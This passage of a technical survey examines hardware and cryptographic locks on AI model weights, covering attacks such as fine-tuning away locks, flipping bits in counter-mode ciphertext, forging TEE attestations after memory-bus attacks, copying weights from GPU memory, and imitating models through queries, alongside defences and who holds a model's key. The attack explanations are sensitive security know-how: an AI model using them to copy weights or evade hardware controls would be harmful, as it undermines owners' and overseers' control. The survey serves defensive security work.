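These numbers are surprisingly low. An attacker with half as much CIFAR-10 data reached 78.53% against the Hardware Protected Neural Network, and even a new network trained on 10,000 photographs should do far better than 26.6%. Wang, Ma and colleagues don't compare their attack with such a network, so a weak attack may explain the result as much as a strong lock does. One cause of the low accuracy may be the zeros. If the weights into and out of a neuron are all zero, slightly changing either set doesn't affect the output, so ordinary training leaves both at zero. An attacker could avoid this by first replacing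 the zeros with small random numbers, but the paper's description of the attack doesn't include this step.

The image networks also started from public weights trained on ImageNet. An attacker could download those weights and fine-tune them on the same 10,000 photographs without using the stolen file. Wang, Ma and colleagues did not test this attack or any model that generates text or images. For other methods, such as training a second network to imitate the first, they rely on the analysis of an earlier lock.

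### Withholding the dominant patterns

*LoREnc* (Ahn, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) withholds patterns that run through a whole weight matrix, rather than particular weights. Singular value decomposition, a standard method, splits any matrix into a sum of simple patterns, ordered by size. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) is the sum of a larger pattern with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2) and a smaller one with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). For the input (1, 1), the full matrix gives (4, 4), but the smaller pattern alone gives (0, 0).

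LoREnc removes the few largest patterns, L, from each weight matrix W and stores only the remainder, W − L, on the user's device. It adds L to an adapter that adjusts the model for one task, then splits the result in two. The dominant part stays in protected hardware as the key, and the other part goes in ordinary storage. An authorised forward pass adds the remainder and both parts together, which restores the original weights plus the intended adapter. The procedure needs no training or data, so a deployer could apply it to a finished model.

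Ahn and colleagues tested the lock on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generates images from text prompts. They measured quality with the CLIP score, which rates how well an image matches its prompt. The original model scored 0.267, and removing four patterns per matrix reduced this to 0.118. They then fine-tuned the locked model for one pass on sets of 100 to 100,000 images. For comparison, they did the same with NNSplitter, an older lock that alters a few selected weights.

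| What the lock withholds | Approximate size | Score when locked | After 1,000 images | After 100,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected weights (NNSplitter) | 2,295 numbers | 0.187 | 0.267 | 0.251 |
| 1 pattern per matrix | 0.4 million | 0.125 | 0.193 | 0.249 |
| 4 patterns per matrix | 1.7 million | 0.118 | 0.159 | 0.231 |
| 16 patterns per matrix | 6.8 million | 0.127 | 0.147 | 0.220 |
| 64 patterns per matrix | 27 million | 0.132 | 0.135 | 0.187 |

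The four LoREnc versions start from similar scores, but the more patterns they withhold, the less the attacker recovers with the same data. Using 100,000 images, the attacker closed about three quarters of the gap when four patterns were missing and about two fifths when 64 were missing. By comparison, 1,000 images were enough to defeat NNSplitter completely. Withholding more patterns also slows the network for the authorised user. On a phone, withholding four patterns added 0.2% to the running time of one part of the network, and withholding 64 added 28%.

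The results for 100,000 images probably understate what an attacker could do. The NNSplitter copy recovered fully with 1,000 images but scored lower with 100,000, which suggests that the training settings themselves reduced the score. If so, the copy with one missing pattern had recovered about as far as those settings allowed. A real attacker could adjust the settings and train for more than one pass.

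Ahn and colleagues also locked two language models. Locking raised the perplexity of Llama 3 by 8,793, but that of the much older GPT-2 by only 120. They didn't try to restore either model's performance by fine-tuning. Four patterns were also too few for Sana-0.6B, a compact image generator, which still drew recognisable dogs and aeroplanes when locked. Making its pictures meaningless took 16 patterns.

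The design looks weak for a deployer that adds a private adapter to a public model. An attacker can get L by subtracting the stored remainder from the public weights. Since L is normally much larger than the private adapter, the protected part of the combined adapter consists mostly of L, and the part on ordinary storage is probably close to the private adapter. Ahn and colleagues did not test this case.

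### What a missing part costs to replace

SpanKey and LoREnc fail to different degrees because they leave different amounts of the model's capability in the file. SpanKey leaves all of it in the weights and trains a refusal on top, so an attacker only has to undo the refusal. LoREnc removes information, so the attacker has to learn a replacement. Removing a lock should then take roughly as much training as relearning what is missing. This is an inference, since neither Ahn and colleagues nor Wang, Ma and colleagues compared the training their attacks needed with training from scratch, but LoREnc's results fit it well.

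An attacker can always ignore the stolen file and start from the best public model, which limits how much work a gate can add. If a public model is nearly as good, even perfect encryption of every weight gives the owner little protection. But the main value of a deployer's fine-tuned model often lies in private records. An outsider without those records can't relearn what the model learned from them, though an employee with access to them can. The experiments study how to protect model makers' property and mostly use public datasets, so they don't measure how much an attacker's lack of data would protect a deployer.

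Replacement and guessing the key are different tasks, though estimates of a lock's strength sometimes confuse them. *SECNEURON* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) encrypts a language model's neurons in groups, according to the tasks they serve. The model maker gives each deployer keys for approved tasks only, and the deployer's software removes the neurons it can't decrypt. For example, a hospital could use a model for diagnosis but not for writing code. In one test, accuracy on malicious code fell from 59% to 15%. Giving a deployer access to another task required a 694-byte key instead of a new 6.4 GB download.

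Wang, Du and colleagues state that recovering a locked task would require a search through 2¹²⁸ keys. If the encryption is sound, that is true of recovering the original neurons exactly. But an attacker only needs neurons that work, and could fine-tune the unlocked part of the model on public code. That part still has a general command of language to build on. The paper does not report testing this attack. Its design is meant to guard against the deployer, but an organisation could use the same method to restrict its own staff, and would face the same attack.

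### Changing weights without reading them

An attacker may also want to change the network that the rightful user runs, and encryption alone does not prevent this. Tessera and SECNEURON both encrypt weights in counter mode, which XORs the data with a pad. Flipping one bit of an encrypted weight therefore flips the same bit of the decrypted weight and leaves every other bit unchanged.

Suppose a weight is the number 5, stored in eight bits as 00000101. The first bit stands for −128, so flipping it gives 10000101, or −128 + 5 = −123. Flipping one bit can change a 16-bit fractional weight even more. In the common half-precision format, flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into 32,768. To make either change, the attacker needs write access to the encrypted weights but not the key.

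An attacker who knows the original weights can choose the new value exactly. To change 5 (00000101) into 7 (00000111), the attacker flips the second bit from the right. To replace a whole layer, the attacker XORs the encrypted layer with its known contents to get the pad, then XORs the pad with a new layer to get a valid encrypted replacement. This could affect deployers that fine-tune an open model and leave some layers unchanged, because anyone can download those layers.

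Naskar warns that a few flipped bits can quietly lower a network's accuracy or make it misclassify chosen inputs. An extremely large weight might normally produce obviously wrong answers, but software using one of Wang, Du and colleagues' decryption methods treats such values as a sign that it lacks the key for a neuron, and removes the neuron. An attacker could therefore delete chosen neurons by flipping one bit in each, and the program would keep running as if the user lacked permission for them.

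### Authentication tags and hash trees

The standard remedy is an authentication tag for each piece of the encrypted file:

t = MAC(Kₐ, P ‖ C)

A message authentication code (MAC) is a function that turns a secret key Kₐ and some data into a short value called a tag. Here the data are P, the piece's address, and C, its encrypted contents. Before using a piece, the hardware recomputes the tag and compares it with the stored one. An attacker who changes C can't compute the matching tag without Kₐ. A plain digest stored beside the file would not work, because the attacker could recompute it after changing C. Including P stops the attacker from swapping two valid pieces along with their tags.

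With a 16-byte tag for every 64 bytes, a 14 GB language model needs 3.5 GB of tags, far too much to keep inside a chip. The tags can be stored in ordinary memory because the attacker can't forge them, but the attacker could save an old piece of the model with its tag and put both back after an update. This replay attack could restore a fault that the update had fixed.

A hash tree prevents replays with very little protected storage. For four pieces of data, A, B, C and D, the system computes a digest of each piece, then one for the pair A and B and one for the pair C and D, and finally a root digest of those two. Only the root, typically 32 bytes, has to stay in protected hardware. To check B, the hardware computes its digest, fetches the digests of A and of the pair C and D, and recomputes the root. If B has been altered or is out of date, the result doesn't match the stored root.

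Naskar sketches this combination for Tessera, with a tag on each 64-byte piece and a tree whose root stays in the secure processor. A mismatch would stop the transfer before the altered weights reached the accelerator. Naskar has not worked out the design or its timing, and a simple version would be slow. A 14 GB model has about 219 million such pieces, so a tree that joins digests in pairs has 28 levels. Checking one 64-byte piece would mean fetching 28 digests, or 896 bytes.

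Keeping the upper levels of the tree on the chip would reduce the number of digests the hardware has to fetch. A level with 65,536 digests takes up 2 MB, half the internal memory of the accelerator in Naskar's Jetson Xavier, and leaves 12 digests to fetch for each piece. Larger pieces would reduce the overhead much further. With 4,096-byte pieces and the same 2 MB on the chip, the hardware would fetch six digests, or 192 bytes, for each piece. But it would then have to read 4,096 bytes to verify even a small part of a layer, which Tessera's 64-byte pieces avoid.

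Weights also allow a simpler solution, because inference reads them without changing them. If each release of the model has its own authentication key, tags from an old release no longer match, so the hardware can detect replays without a tree. A program that copies the whole model into a TEE can verify the file just once, as it loads, provided that the TEE then protects its own memory from changes.

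Tags and trees do not stop a thief from removing the lock, because the thief can run a stolen copy with software that ignores them. They protect only the authorised machine, and only the weights they cover. ADALOC and LoREnc leave most of the network unencrypted on ordinary storage, so a deployer using either would need tags for those weights too.

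## Can the key or the decrypted weights be taken from authorised hardware?

Authentication tags and hash trees protect an authorised machine from tampering, but an attacker who reaches such a machine may prefer to steal from it. There are four things to take, and losing one doesn't always mean losing the others:

- the device key, which unwraps the model keys prepared for that machine
- the attestation key, which the hardware uses to sign statements about itself, and which lets a thief pass off an ordinary computer as a protected one
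- the decrypted weights in memory
- the model's function, which an attacker copies by training another network on the model's answers, without seeing a key or a weight

### A key that leaked from a secure element

Even a secure element can leak its private key, although these chips go through the strictest security evaluations and engineers often treat them as unbreakable. In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) extracted a private key from the YubiKey 5, a login token built around an Infineon secure element.

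The key was for ECDSA, a common signature method. To sign a message, the chip picks a fresh secret number k and computes

s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod n

where h is a digest of the message, d is the private key, n is a fixed large prime, and r is a number that the chip derives from k and publishes with the signature. Only k and d are secret, so anyone who learns k for a single signature can solve for the private key:

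d = (sk − h)/r mod n

For example, with n = 11, h = 5, r = 4, d = 3 and k = 2, the chip publishes s = 3. A thief who knows k can recover d by computing (3·2 − 5)/4 = 1/4, which is 3 modulo 11 because 4·3 = 12 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11.

Infineon's software took a varying amount of time to compute k⁻¹, and the chip's electromagnetic emissions revealed the variation. The attack requires physical access and expensive equipment, according to the public vulnerability record, GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2024-45678* (2024). NinjaLab, Roche's company, says it first worked on a similar Infineon chip in a programmable product, then demonstrated the attack on a real YubiKey.

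*Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) reports that Infineon patched the flaw quickly. YubiKeys with firmware 5.7 or later and YubiHSM 2 devices (small hardware security modules) with version 2.4.0 or later are safe from it. GCVE warns that other products using the same Infineon software may be vulnerable.

EUCLEAK extracts a signing key, so it doesn't show that a chip would leak when it unwraps a model key with AES or RSA, which are different calculations. The attack is more relevant to a secure element that signs a permission for each batch of forward passes, because a thief who copied the signing key could issue permissions without the chip. Roche studied login tokens, and a deployer that gave its staff such tokens would have the same problem if one went missing long enough for a thief to copy its key.

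### Watching the memory of a TEE

A TEE on a server keeps most of its data in ordinary memory modules and encrypts it as it leaves the processor. On current servers this encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted bytes. An attacker who monitors the wires between the processor and memory can't decrypt these bytes but can tell when a value is repeated at the same address. If the attacker also knows which values a program is likely to write, they can work out which encrypted bytes correspond to which values. When the program is producing a signature, this can reveal the secret number k, which lets the attacker calculate the private key using the formula above.

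Intel accepted the weakness of deterministic encryption to protect more memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel's older design for PCs avoided deterministic encryption but protected at most 512 MB, while the server version covers up to 1 TB.

Researchers published three attacks on server memory in the autumn of 2025. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. SGX is Intel's TEE for single programs, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines.

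| Attack | Hardware | Cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | The key that signs SGX attestations |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with the newer DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Intel's attestation signing key; on AMD, signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine |

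The costs come from SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, Chuang and colleagues, and KU Leuven, whose researchers helped build Battering RAM. Earlier work had estimated that monitoring a memory bus cost about $170,000, which made the threat easy to dismiss as a laboratory exercise. Chuang and colleagues built their equipment from second-hand parts.

The attacks are also quick. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, gives times of under 45 minutes for WireTap and about 15 minutes for TEE.fail. Press coverage quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) gives three minutes for TEE.fail and notes that the attacker must also control the operating system's kernel. A server's operator normally has that control already, but an outsider would need to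 gain both it and physical access to the server.

WireTap and TEE.fail only read memory traffic. Battering RAM redirects memory addresses so that the attacker's own requests reach protected data, which lets the attacker change the data as well as read it. KU Leuven says the attack leaves no trace and gives data-centre maintenance staff as an example of people with enough access to carry it out. The same team's earlier attack, BadRAM, used equipment worth $10, according to SecurityWeek (2025). Intel and AMD responded to BadRAM with software fixes, which Battering RAM bypasses.

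### What the chip makers will fix

Intel agrees that WireTap and Battering RAM can reach SGX attestation keys, but says its memory encryption isn't designed to stop physical attacks of this kind, and didn't plan to add them to the public list of vulnerabilities. It recommends an integrity mode on newer Xeon processors as extra protection against Battering RAM and similar attacks, but not against passive listening. Intel kept the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025), its announcement about the later attack. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also treats physical attacks as out of scope and therefore rules out any mitigation.

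According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change the memory encryption in existing processors. A software update therefore can't fix the weakness, which will remain for as long as the servers are in use.

The risk of theft depends on where the authorised machine is. At a large cloud company's data centre, a thief would have to get past guards or recruit an insider. But a model maker who sends encrypted weights to a customer's own server room relies on the TEE to resist the customer, who can open the case at leisure. A deployer running a gated model in its own building faces a similar risk from its technicians.

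### One attestation key, many models

Suppose 40 models each have a key service that releases the model's key to any genuine, up-to-date Intel machine running approved software. A thief who extracts the device key from a machine holding two of those models can unwrap those two models' keys. The other 38 stay safe because nobody wrapped their keys for that machine.

A thief with an attestation key can ask for all 40. For each key service, the thief writes a report that falsely claims the approved software measurement, adds the thief's own public key, and signs it with the stolen key. Every safeguard works as designed, but the signature leads back to Intel's certificates, so the service accepts the report and sends a model key that the thief can read. The thief can do the same for next year's models until the chip maker or the key holder revokes the stolen key.

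Chuang and colleagues obtained such a key from a machine with Intel's highest trust status, "UpToDate", and could then sign reports on any computer, even one without a TEE. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes one forged report that contained nonsensical measurements and still passed Intel's standard verification with "UpToDate" status. A key service that checks measurements against its policy would reject that report, but a thief could forge one with the approved values.

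The closest test of an attack on key release comes from Secret Network, a blockchain that runs private programs on SGX machines and gives each newly admitted machine a shared secret. The WireTap researchers joined its test network with a forged attestation and received that secret. The TEE.fail researchers obtained the network's master key without forging anything, by extracting one machine's private key from its TEE. A fleet of servers that share one model key would have the same weakness.

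A valid GPU attestation does not necessarily show that the machine requesting a key is protected. Chuang and colleagues presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as if it came from their own. They then ran a notebook server and a language-model front end outside any TEE, and both still passed Nvidia's attestation. They did not steal model weights, but a key service that accepted the same evidence would have sent a key to an unprotected machine.

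### Forging AMD reports with software alone

AMD keeps its attestation key in a separate security processor, not in main memory, so the TEE.fail attack did not obtain it. Shen and Qin found another way to forge AMD reports, without physical access to the machine, in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026).

Each AMD chip has a secret root seed R in its fuses. The chip derives signing keys from the seed by applying a one-way hash function H, and the number of times depends on the firmware version v. In simplified form, the firmware receives

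Sᵥ = H(H(…H(R)…)), with 255 − v hashes

Version 10 gets R hashed 245 times, and version 12 gets R hashed 243 times. Firmware 12 can hash its value twice more to get version 10's value, but nobody can reverse the hash to get version 12's value from version 10's. An attacker who breaks an old version can therefore sign reports only for that version and earlier ones, and a careful key service rejects those reports.

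An attacker who has the seed R can compute the keys for all versions. Shen and Qin recovered it from an EPYC 7413, one of AMD's "Milan" processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. They ran their own code on the security processor by exploiting a flaw that AMD had acknowledged in 2021. The hardware stopped that code from reading the fuses but didn't properly stop it from writing to them, which let them work out the seed.

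The attacker needs full control of the host and must be able to replace its firmware, which an operator can do remotely. SEV-SNP is meant to resist an attacker with this access, so AMD can't dismiss the attack as physical. Shen and Qin reported the attack's two parts to AMD in January and April 2026, and AMD published a notice about the January part. Shen and Qin's suggested remedies are mostly changes to parts of the chip that are fixed at manufacture. A key holder who wants protection sooner could refuse reports from Milan processors, although this would also exclude machines that haven't been compromised.

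### Accepting only listed machines

The chip maker's certificate ties a stolen attestation key to the identity number of the chip it came from, so every report the thief forges with the key carries that number. A key service that accepts only listed chips would reject these reports unless the thief took the key from a listed chip.

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) turns this into a simple system. An organisation records the number of each chip it controls and signs a certificate for it. When a machine requests a key, the key service verifies the usual attestation and then compares the chip's number with the one in the certificate. If the organisation sells a machine or suspects a theft, it can revoke the certificate without waiting for the chip maker.

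The extra step added 5.2 milliseconds (36%) to attestation verification for Intel TDX and 5.5 milliseconds (4.5%) for SGX, where a remote Microsoft service did the verification. Both delays are trivial for something that happens when a server starts. Leaving out a TPM removes one component that an attacker could break, which is a better argument for the design than its speed. Sakurai, who works for a confidential-computing company, counts speed as an advantage because designs that add a TPM can take 300 to 550 milliseconds, but that delay hardly matters at start-up either.

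Intel has a similar system, Platform Ownership Endorsements, for its processors. The Ritual engineer's post complained in 2026 that Intel had not shipped the tools, but they were available by September, according to Sakurai. Intel's version uses an identity number that changes when the owner resets the machine, which invalidates earlier endorsements. Another group, Proof of Cloud, sends people to confirm where a machine is before adding it to a shared register.

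These systems would suit a deployer well, because an organisation can list its own machines without involving the model maker. But they still depend on the physical security of those machines. Sakurai assumes that nobody can physically attack a listed machine, so it does not protect against a technician who can open one. Similarly, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that every blockchain network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already vetted its operators or began to do so.

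The chip maker is a further exception, because it knows the attestation keys or the secrets behind them and could sign a false report for a listed chip. The Ritual engineer speculates that a government could order a chip maker to hand over such keys. Checking reports against a list of chips would not detect forgeries made with them.

### Decrypted weights in GPU memory

An attacker may not need a key if the weights are readable while the model runs. On small devices without isolation, reading them takes only administrator rights, as Naskar showed by copying loaded networks on a Jetson board. Data-centre GPUs with a TEE are harder to attack, and there are two descriptions of how well they protect the weights.

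Asad and Grunseid describe the weights as protected the whole time they are on the processor, in GPU memory and on the links between them. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, agree that Nvidia's confidential mode encrypts the links and blocks unauthorised access to GPU memory, but point out that the memory holds the weights unencrypted because encrypting it would slow every forward pass. Both accounts can be right. The access controls stop other software from reading the weights, but someone who bypassed those controls with a hardware probe or altered firmware would find the weights unencrypted.

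Jain and colleagues argue this from the design and did not attack a GPU in confidential mode. A probe would also be harder to attach than the interposers of 2025, because a data-centre GPU's memory usually sits in the same package as the processor, with no slot between them.

The danger is less hypothetical without confidential mode. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes an attacker who shares a GPU with a victim and uses Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing nearby cells, to gain read access to all of the GPU's memory. The attacker copied weights from a running language model and compared simple statistics for each layer, such as the average and the share of zeros, with those of public models. Fine-tuned versions matched their own family with a similarity above 0.99, while other families scored 0.29 or less in the comparisons with Llama 2 and Llama 3. This identified the model's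 family, but the paper leaves rebuilding a working copy to future work.

Jain and colleagues reconstructed up to 11 GB of a Llama model in about eight hours from raw copies of a GPU's memory. They rearranged pieces of the copied memory until the result gave a known correct answer. There were few pieces to arrange because standard serving software stores weights in long unbroken stretches.

Their defence, CloakLM, scatters the weights across randomly assigned 2 MB pages of GPU memory and keeps a private map of the pages for the authorised software. With Llama 3.1 8B, the share of the model stored in unbroken stretches fell from 91% to 2%, and the researchers could no longer rebuild even 64 MB in the same eight hours. 64 MB fills 32 pages, which can be ordered in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways.

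CloakLM also changes the order in which layers cross the link from the processor to the GPU, and fills the link's spare capacity with dummy traffic. Jain and colleagues had no hardware for tapping the link, so they emulated the attack in software on a small network that sorts inputs into two categories. Changing the order cut the accuracy of the stolen copy from about 90% to about 50%, the same as guessing. The dummy traffic increased the time to copy 48 GB of GPU memory from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes, a delay unlikely to stop a thief.

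The defence adds little overhead. It did not measurably slow forward passes, but the extra traffic lengthened loading by 9.1 seconds for a model with 8 billion weights, 16.1 seconds for 14 billion and 35.5 seconds for 30 billion. Jain and colleagues report 1.1 seconds per gigabyte, which matches these times only if each weight takes one byte. Shuffling the pages takes about 1.5 seconds per GPU. They suggest repeating it every 1,000 passes against an attacker who keeps watching, and call the overhead negligible. At 50 passes a second, though, that would mean a 1.5-second pause after every 20 seconds of work, or about 7% of the running time.

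Shuffling pages protects the weights much less when the original model is public. Each page holds about a million two-byte weights, so an attacker could match it with the public version, much as other attackers restored shuffled rows. Jain and colleagues did not test this attack, but it would affect any deployer that fine-tunes an open model.

CloakLM also requires a trusted host, including its operating system and drivers, because anyone who controls them can read the map. On its own, it therefore protects only against other tenants on the same hardware and people tapping the links, not against the deployer's own administrators.

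### Copying the function from its answers

Even perfect hardware has to give its users the model's answers. Take again the network of three neurons,

y = 3 max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) − 2 max(0, −x₁ + 4x₂)

and suppose that an authorised user can't see any of the weights. The user knows only that there are two middle neurons, and that the output adds a multiple of one and subtracts a multiple of the other. Four questions are enough:

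| Input | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 6 | −2 | −8 | 3 |

Only one function of this form fits all four answers:

y = max(0, 6x₁ − 3x₂) − max(0, −2x₁ + 8x₂)

For the input (3, 1) the copy gives 15 − 2 = 13, as the original does, and the two networks agree on every other input. All six weights in the copy differ from the originals, so the user has the whole function but has not recovered the weight file.

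A key can't stop an authorised user from collecting the same answers an ungated network would give, because the gated network has to answer correctly when the key is present. Encrypting the answers in transit doesn't help, since the user has to be able to read them.

Large networks have too many weights to solve for in this way, so the attacker trains another model to imitate the network using many recorded answers. This is easier when the service returns a score for every category, because each answer can contain more information. With 1,000 categories, the name of the top category contains at most about 10 bits, while a full set of two-byte scores can contain up to 16,000 bits.

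The usual measure of success is fidelity, the share of inputs on which the copy and the original agree. If the original is right 90% of the time and the copy agrees with it on 95% of inputs, the copy is right 85% to 95% of the time.

An attacker needs little data to imitate a network that does an easy task. In Yan's experiments, a new network trained on 5,000 labelled digits classified 96.9% of test digits correctly. An attacker without labels could get them by running 5,000 unlabelled digits through an authorised machine, and if that machine rarely made mistakes, the new network should be nearly as accurate. Copying a language model takes far more data. Collecting 100,000 answers of 500 tokens each, or 50 million tokens in total, would take nearly 12 days at 50 tokens a second, or 14 hours with 20 sessions running at once. That might capture how a fine-tuned model handles one kind of document.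 It would not capture all the knowledge in a large model, though the attacker can start from a public model that already contains much of it.

The locks on stolen weights also look weaker than they did in tests if the attacker can query an authorised machine. In several of those tests, the attacker had only a copied file and a small share of the training data. With queries, the attacker can have the machine label as many new examples as needed, then retrain the stolen copy on them.

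A cap on the number of runs, such as the one Kiri and colleagues enforce on a microcontroller, limits how many answers anyone can collect, but it has to allow ordinary use. A hospital that runs 200 scans a day through a diagnostic model produces 73,000 answers a year. If it stores them with the scans, the archive is already a training set for a copy of the model, and an employee who copied the archive would not need to query the model at all. Guarding those records may matter as much to a deployer as guarding the weights.

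### Which attacks each gate withstands

The table below compares the main kinds of gate. It leaves out imitation, which works against all of them. Most of the results come from research on protecting makers' property. The entries on attacking a TEE that holds masks or missing weights are inferences from the memory-bus attacks.

| Gate | Attacker has a copied file | Attacker controls the software on an authorised machine | Attacker has physical access to that machine |
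|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware key unlocks weights into ordinary memory | Encrypted weights stay secret; retraining might replace them if the rest of the file is readable | Copies the decrypted weights | Can copy the weights, and may be able to extract a key from the chip |
| Key service releases weights to a TEE after attestation | Encrypted weights stay secret | Can't normally read the weights; on AMD Milan, can forge reports and request the model key | On recent Intel servers, can extract an attestation key and request the keys of many models |
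| Engine decrypts weights beside the accelerator (Tessera, not yet built) | Encrypted weights stay secret | Can't read the weights by design, but can alter them | Untested |
| Key bits set the signs of neurons (HPNN) | Can use some large networks with a wrong key, or retrain to about 80% accuracy | Recovers every key bit by querying, in under two hours in tests | Untested |
| GPU holds scrambled weights and a TEE masks the activations | Recovers a fine-tuned model almost fully if the original is public | Recovers each matrix's secret order in minutes to hours if the TEE reuses masks | Can attack the TEE that holds the masks |
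| Network learns to refuse without a key (SpanKey) | Restores 97.9% accuracy on digits with 50 labelled examples | Captures one valid key and reuses it | Can do the same |
| Protected hardware holds missing weights or patterns (ADALOC, LoREnc) | Restores part of the performance, and less of it when more is missing | Untested | Can attack the TEE that holds the missing part |

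## Who should hold the key, and why might a deployer want it?

Whoever holds the key to a gate decides where the network runs and when it stops. In most published designs, the model maker or a company acting for it holds the key. A deployer, a neutral custodian or a government could hold it instead, and each would use it for different purposes.

### Answering for someone else's model

A deployer is responsible for a model it did not train. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on who should control openly published models, Gomes (2026) writes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes an organisation liable for harm caused by a modified model it deploys.

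Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* summarises joint guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. When a maker hosts its model as an online service, it often supplies guardrails and monitoring. An open-weight model often arrives as a file without either, and the maker's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable." The deployer may then have to filter inputs, moderate outputs, restrict access and keep people in charge. Microsoft and NVIDIA also advise verifying a cryptographic signature on the file, because someone may have changed the model after its release. Fine-tuning or compressing a model can weaken its protections without affecting how well it does its job, so a performance test might not reveal the change.

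The guidance shows that deployers have more of the responsibility for control, but not that they need hardware keys, which are not among the measures Help Net Security lists. The argument for a key depends on what a responsible deployer must be able to do.

One reason a deployer might want the key is to be able to stop the model without the maker's help. Suppose a hospital group has fine-tuned a diagnostic model and installed it at 12 sites, then discovers that it misreads images from one type of scanner. The group could tell 12 administrators to delete the file and hope nobody kept a copy. But if each copy runs only in a TEE that needs hourly permission from the group's key, the group can refuse the next renewal. Every copy then stops within an hour, including any the group has lost track of.

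The deployer also wants to prevent outsiders from changing the model or taking it away. A maker that holds the key could stop the hospital's scans over an unpaid bill or a change of policy. If the maker went bankrupt, the scans might stop even if no one decided to stop them.

A deployer that owns its machines can turn them off, so a key adds little control over a single locked server. A key is more useful where the deployer's control is incomplete, as with a rented server, a contractor's laptop or a copy that an employee has taken home. It also adds little for an unmodified open model, because anyone can download a working copy.

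### Stopping a model and keeping it running

The deployer wants to be the only party with a veto over whether the network runs. Keeping a key in its own secure element gives the deployer a veto, but whether anyone else has one depends on what other keys the network needs.

With an open model, the deployer can encrypt its own copy under its own key, and the maker has no further part in running it. If the weights are secret, the maker encrypts the file before delivery. The deployer could ask for a second lock so that the network needs both keys, but then either party can stop it from running. To remove the maker's veto, the deployer would have to obtain the maker's key or persuade the maker to leave a copy of it with a third party they both trust.

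A brief search found no published proposal for a third party's network that fails without a key the deployer keeps in a secure element. Several designs contain part of this idea.

Forzani's Princeton thesis (2026) describes a hardware switch that disables or slows a GPU on the command of a trusted outside monitor. The command is a 64-byte encrypted message. The chip authenticates it with a stored secret key, and a counter prevents replay of old commands. Forzani uses hardware because software safeguards run at the same level as the model they constrain, where a capable enough adversary could get around them. A deployer could hold this key, but would use it to stop or slow the network rather than to enable it. The GPU keeps running if an attacker blocks the message, and a stolen copy of the weights works normally on any GPU without the switch.

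*A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (2026) describes a system, KeyObf, that comes closer to a gate. KeyObf multiplies weights by a secret amount and splits the correction into two factors, one stored in the model and the other used as the key. For example, the first neuron of the small network used earlier has weights 2 and −1. Multiplying them by 6 gives 12 and −6, and the correction of 1/6 could be split into 1/2, stored in the model, and 1/3, the key. For the input (3, 1), the stored weights give 30. Multiplying by the stored factor gives 15, and multiplying that by the key gives the correct value, 5. Without the key, the neuron outputs 15 and the network outputs 43 instead of 13.

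KeyObf is for makers who deliver a model to someone else's machines and want only authorised recipients to get correct answers. A deployer might apply the same scaling to a finished model. But if the original weights were public, a thief could divide a scaled weight by its original, such as 12 by 2, and recover the secret scaling factor, much as other attackers matched scrambled rows with public ones.

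Other designs could give the deployer control with only a change of roles. In Kiri and colleagues' microcontroller system, the user must get authorisation from the model provider, which also installs the keys and the model on the device. A deployer that set up the device itself could issue the permissions instead. Yan's SpanKey already gives the secret to the deployer, but it works in software, and fine-tuning easily removed the lock in tests.

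For an open model, a deployer could combine existing parts. It would verify the maker's signature, encrypt the weights under its own key, add authentication tags and release the key only to TEEs on machines it has listed. A secure element would sign a permission for each hour or each batch of tokens, and the TEE would stop inference without one. This combination is an inference from designs that mostly protect makers, and its security would still depend on the TEE. The deployer would also have to decide who can authorize the secure element to sign. A chip that signs whatever its host requests will also sign for an intruder who controls the host, so signing would have to require a physical button press or approval from a separate machine.

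### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A court battle over Claude, Anthropic's language model, shows how seriously a deployer can take a maker's influence. It did not involve hardware keys.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Department of War, as the government has called the Department of Defense since 2025, prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two because it did not believe Claude was safe for either use. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, said at a meeting in February 2026 that the department had other vendors who "would never hold any veto power" over it, according to the undisputed account in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District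 of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Three days later, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. In an internal memorandum, Emil Michael, an under secretary, set out the department's concern that Anthropic might try to disable the model or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the department would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party." Michael later added that Anthropic had expected the department to call it in real time for any exception to its two prohibitions. A maker would have these powers if it held the key to a gate and renewed permission at short intervals.

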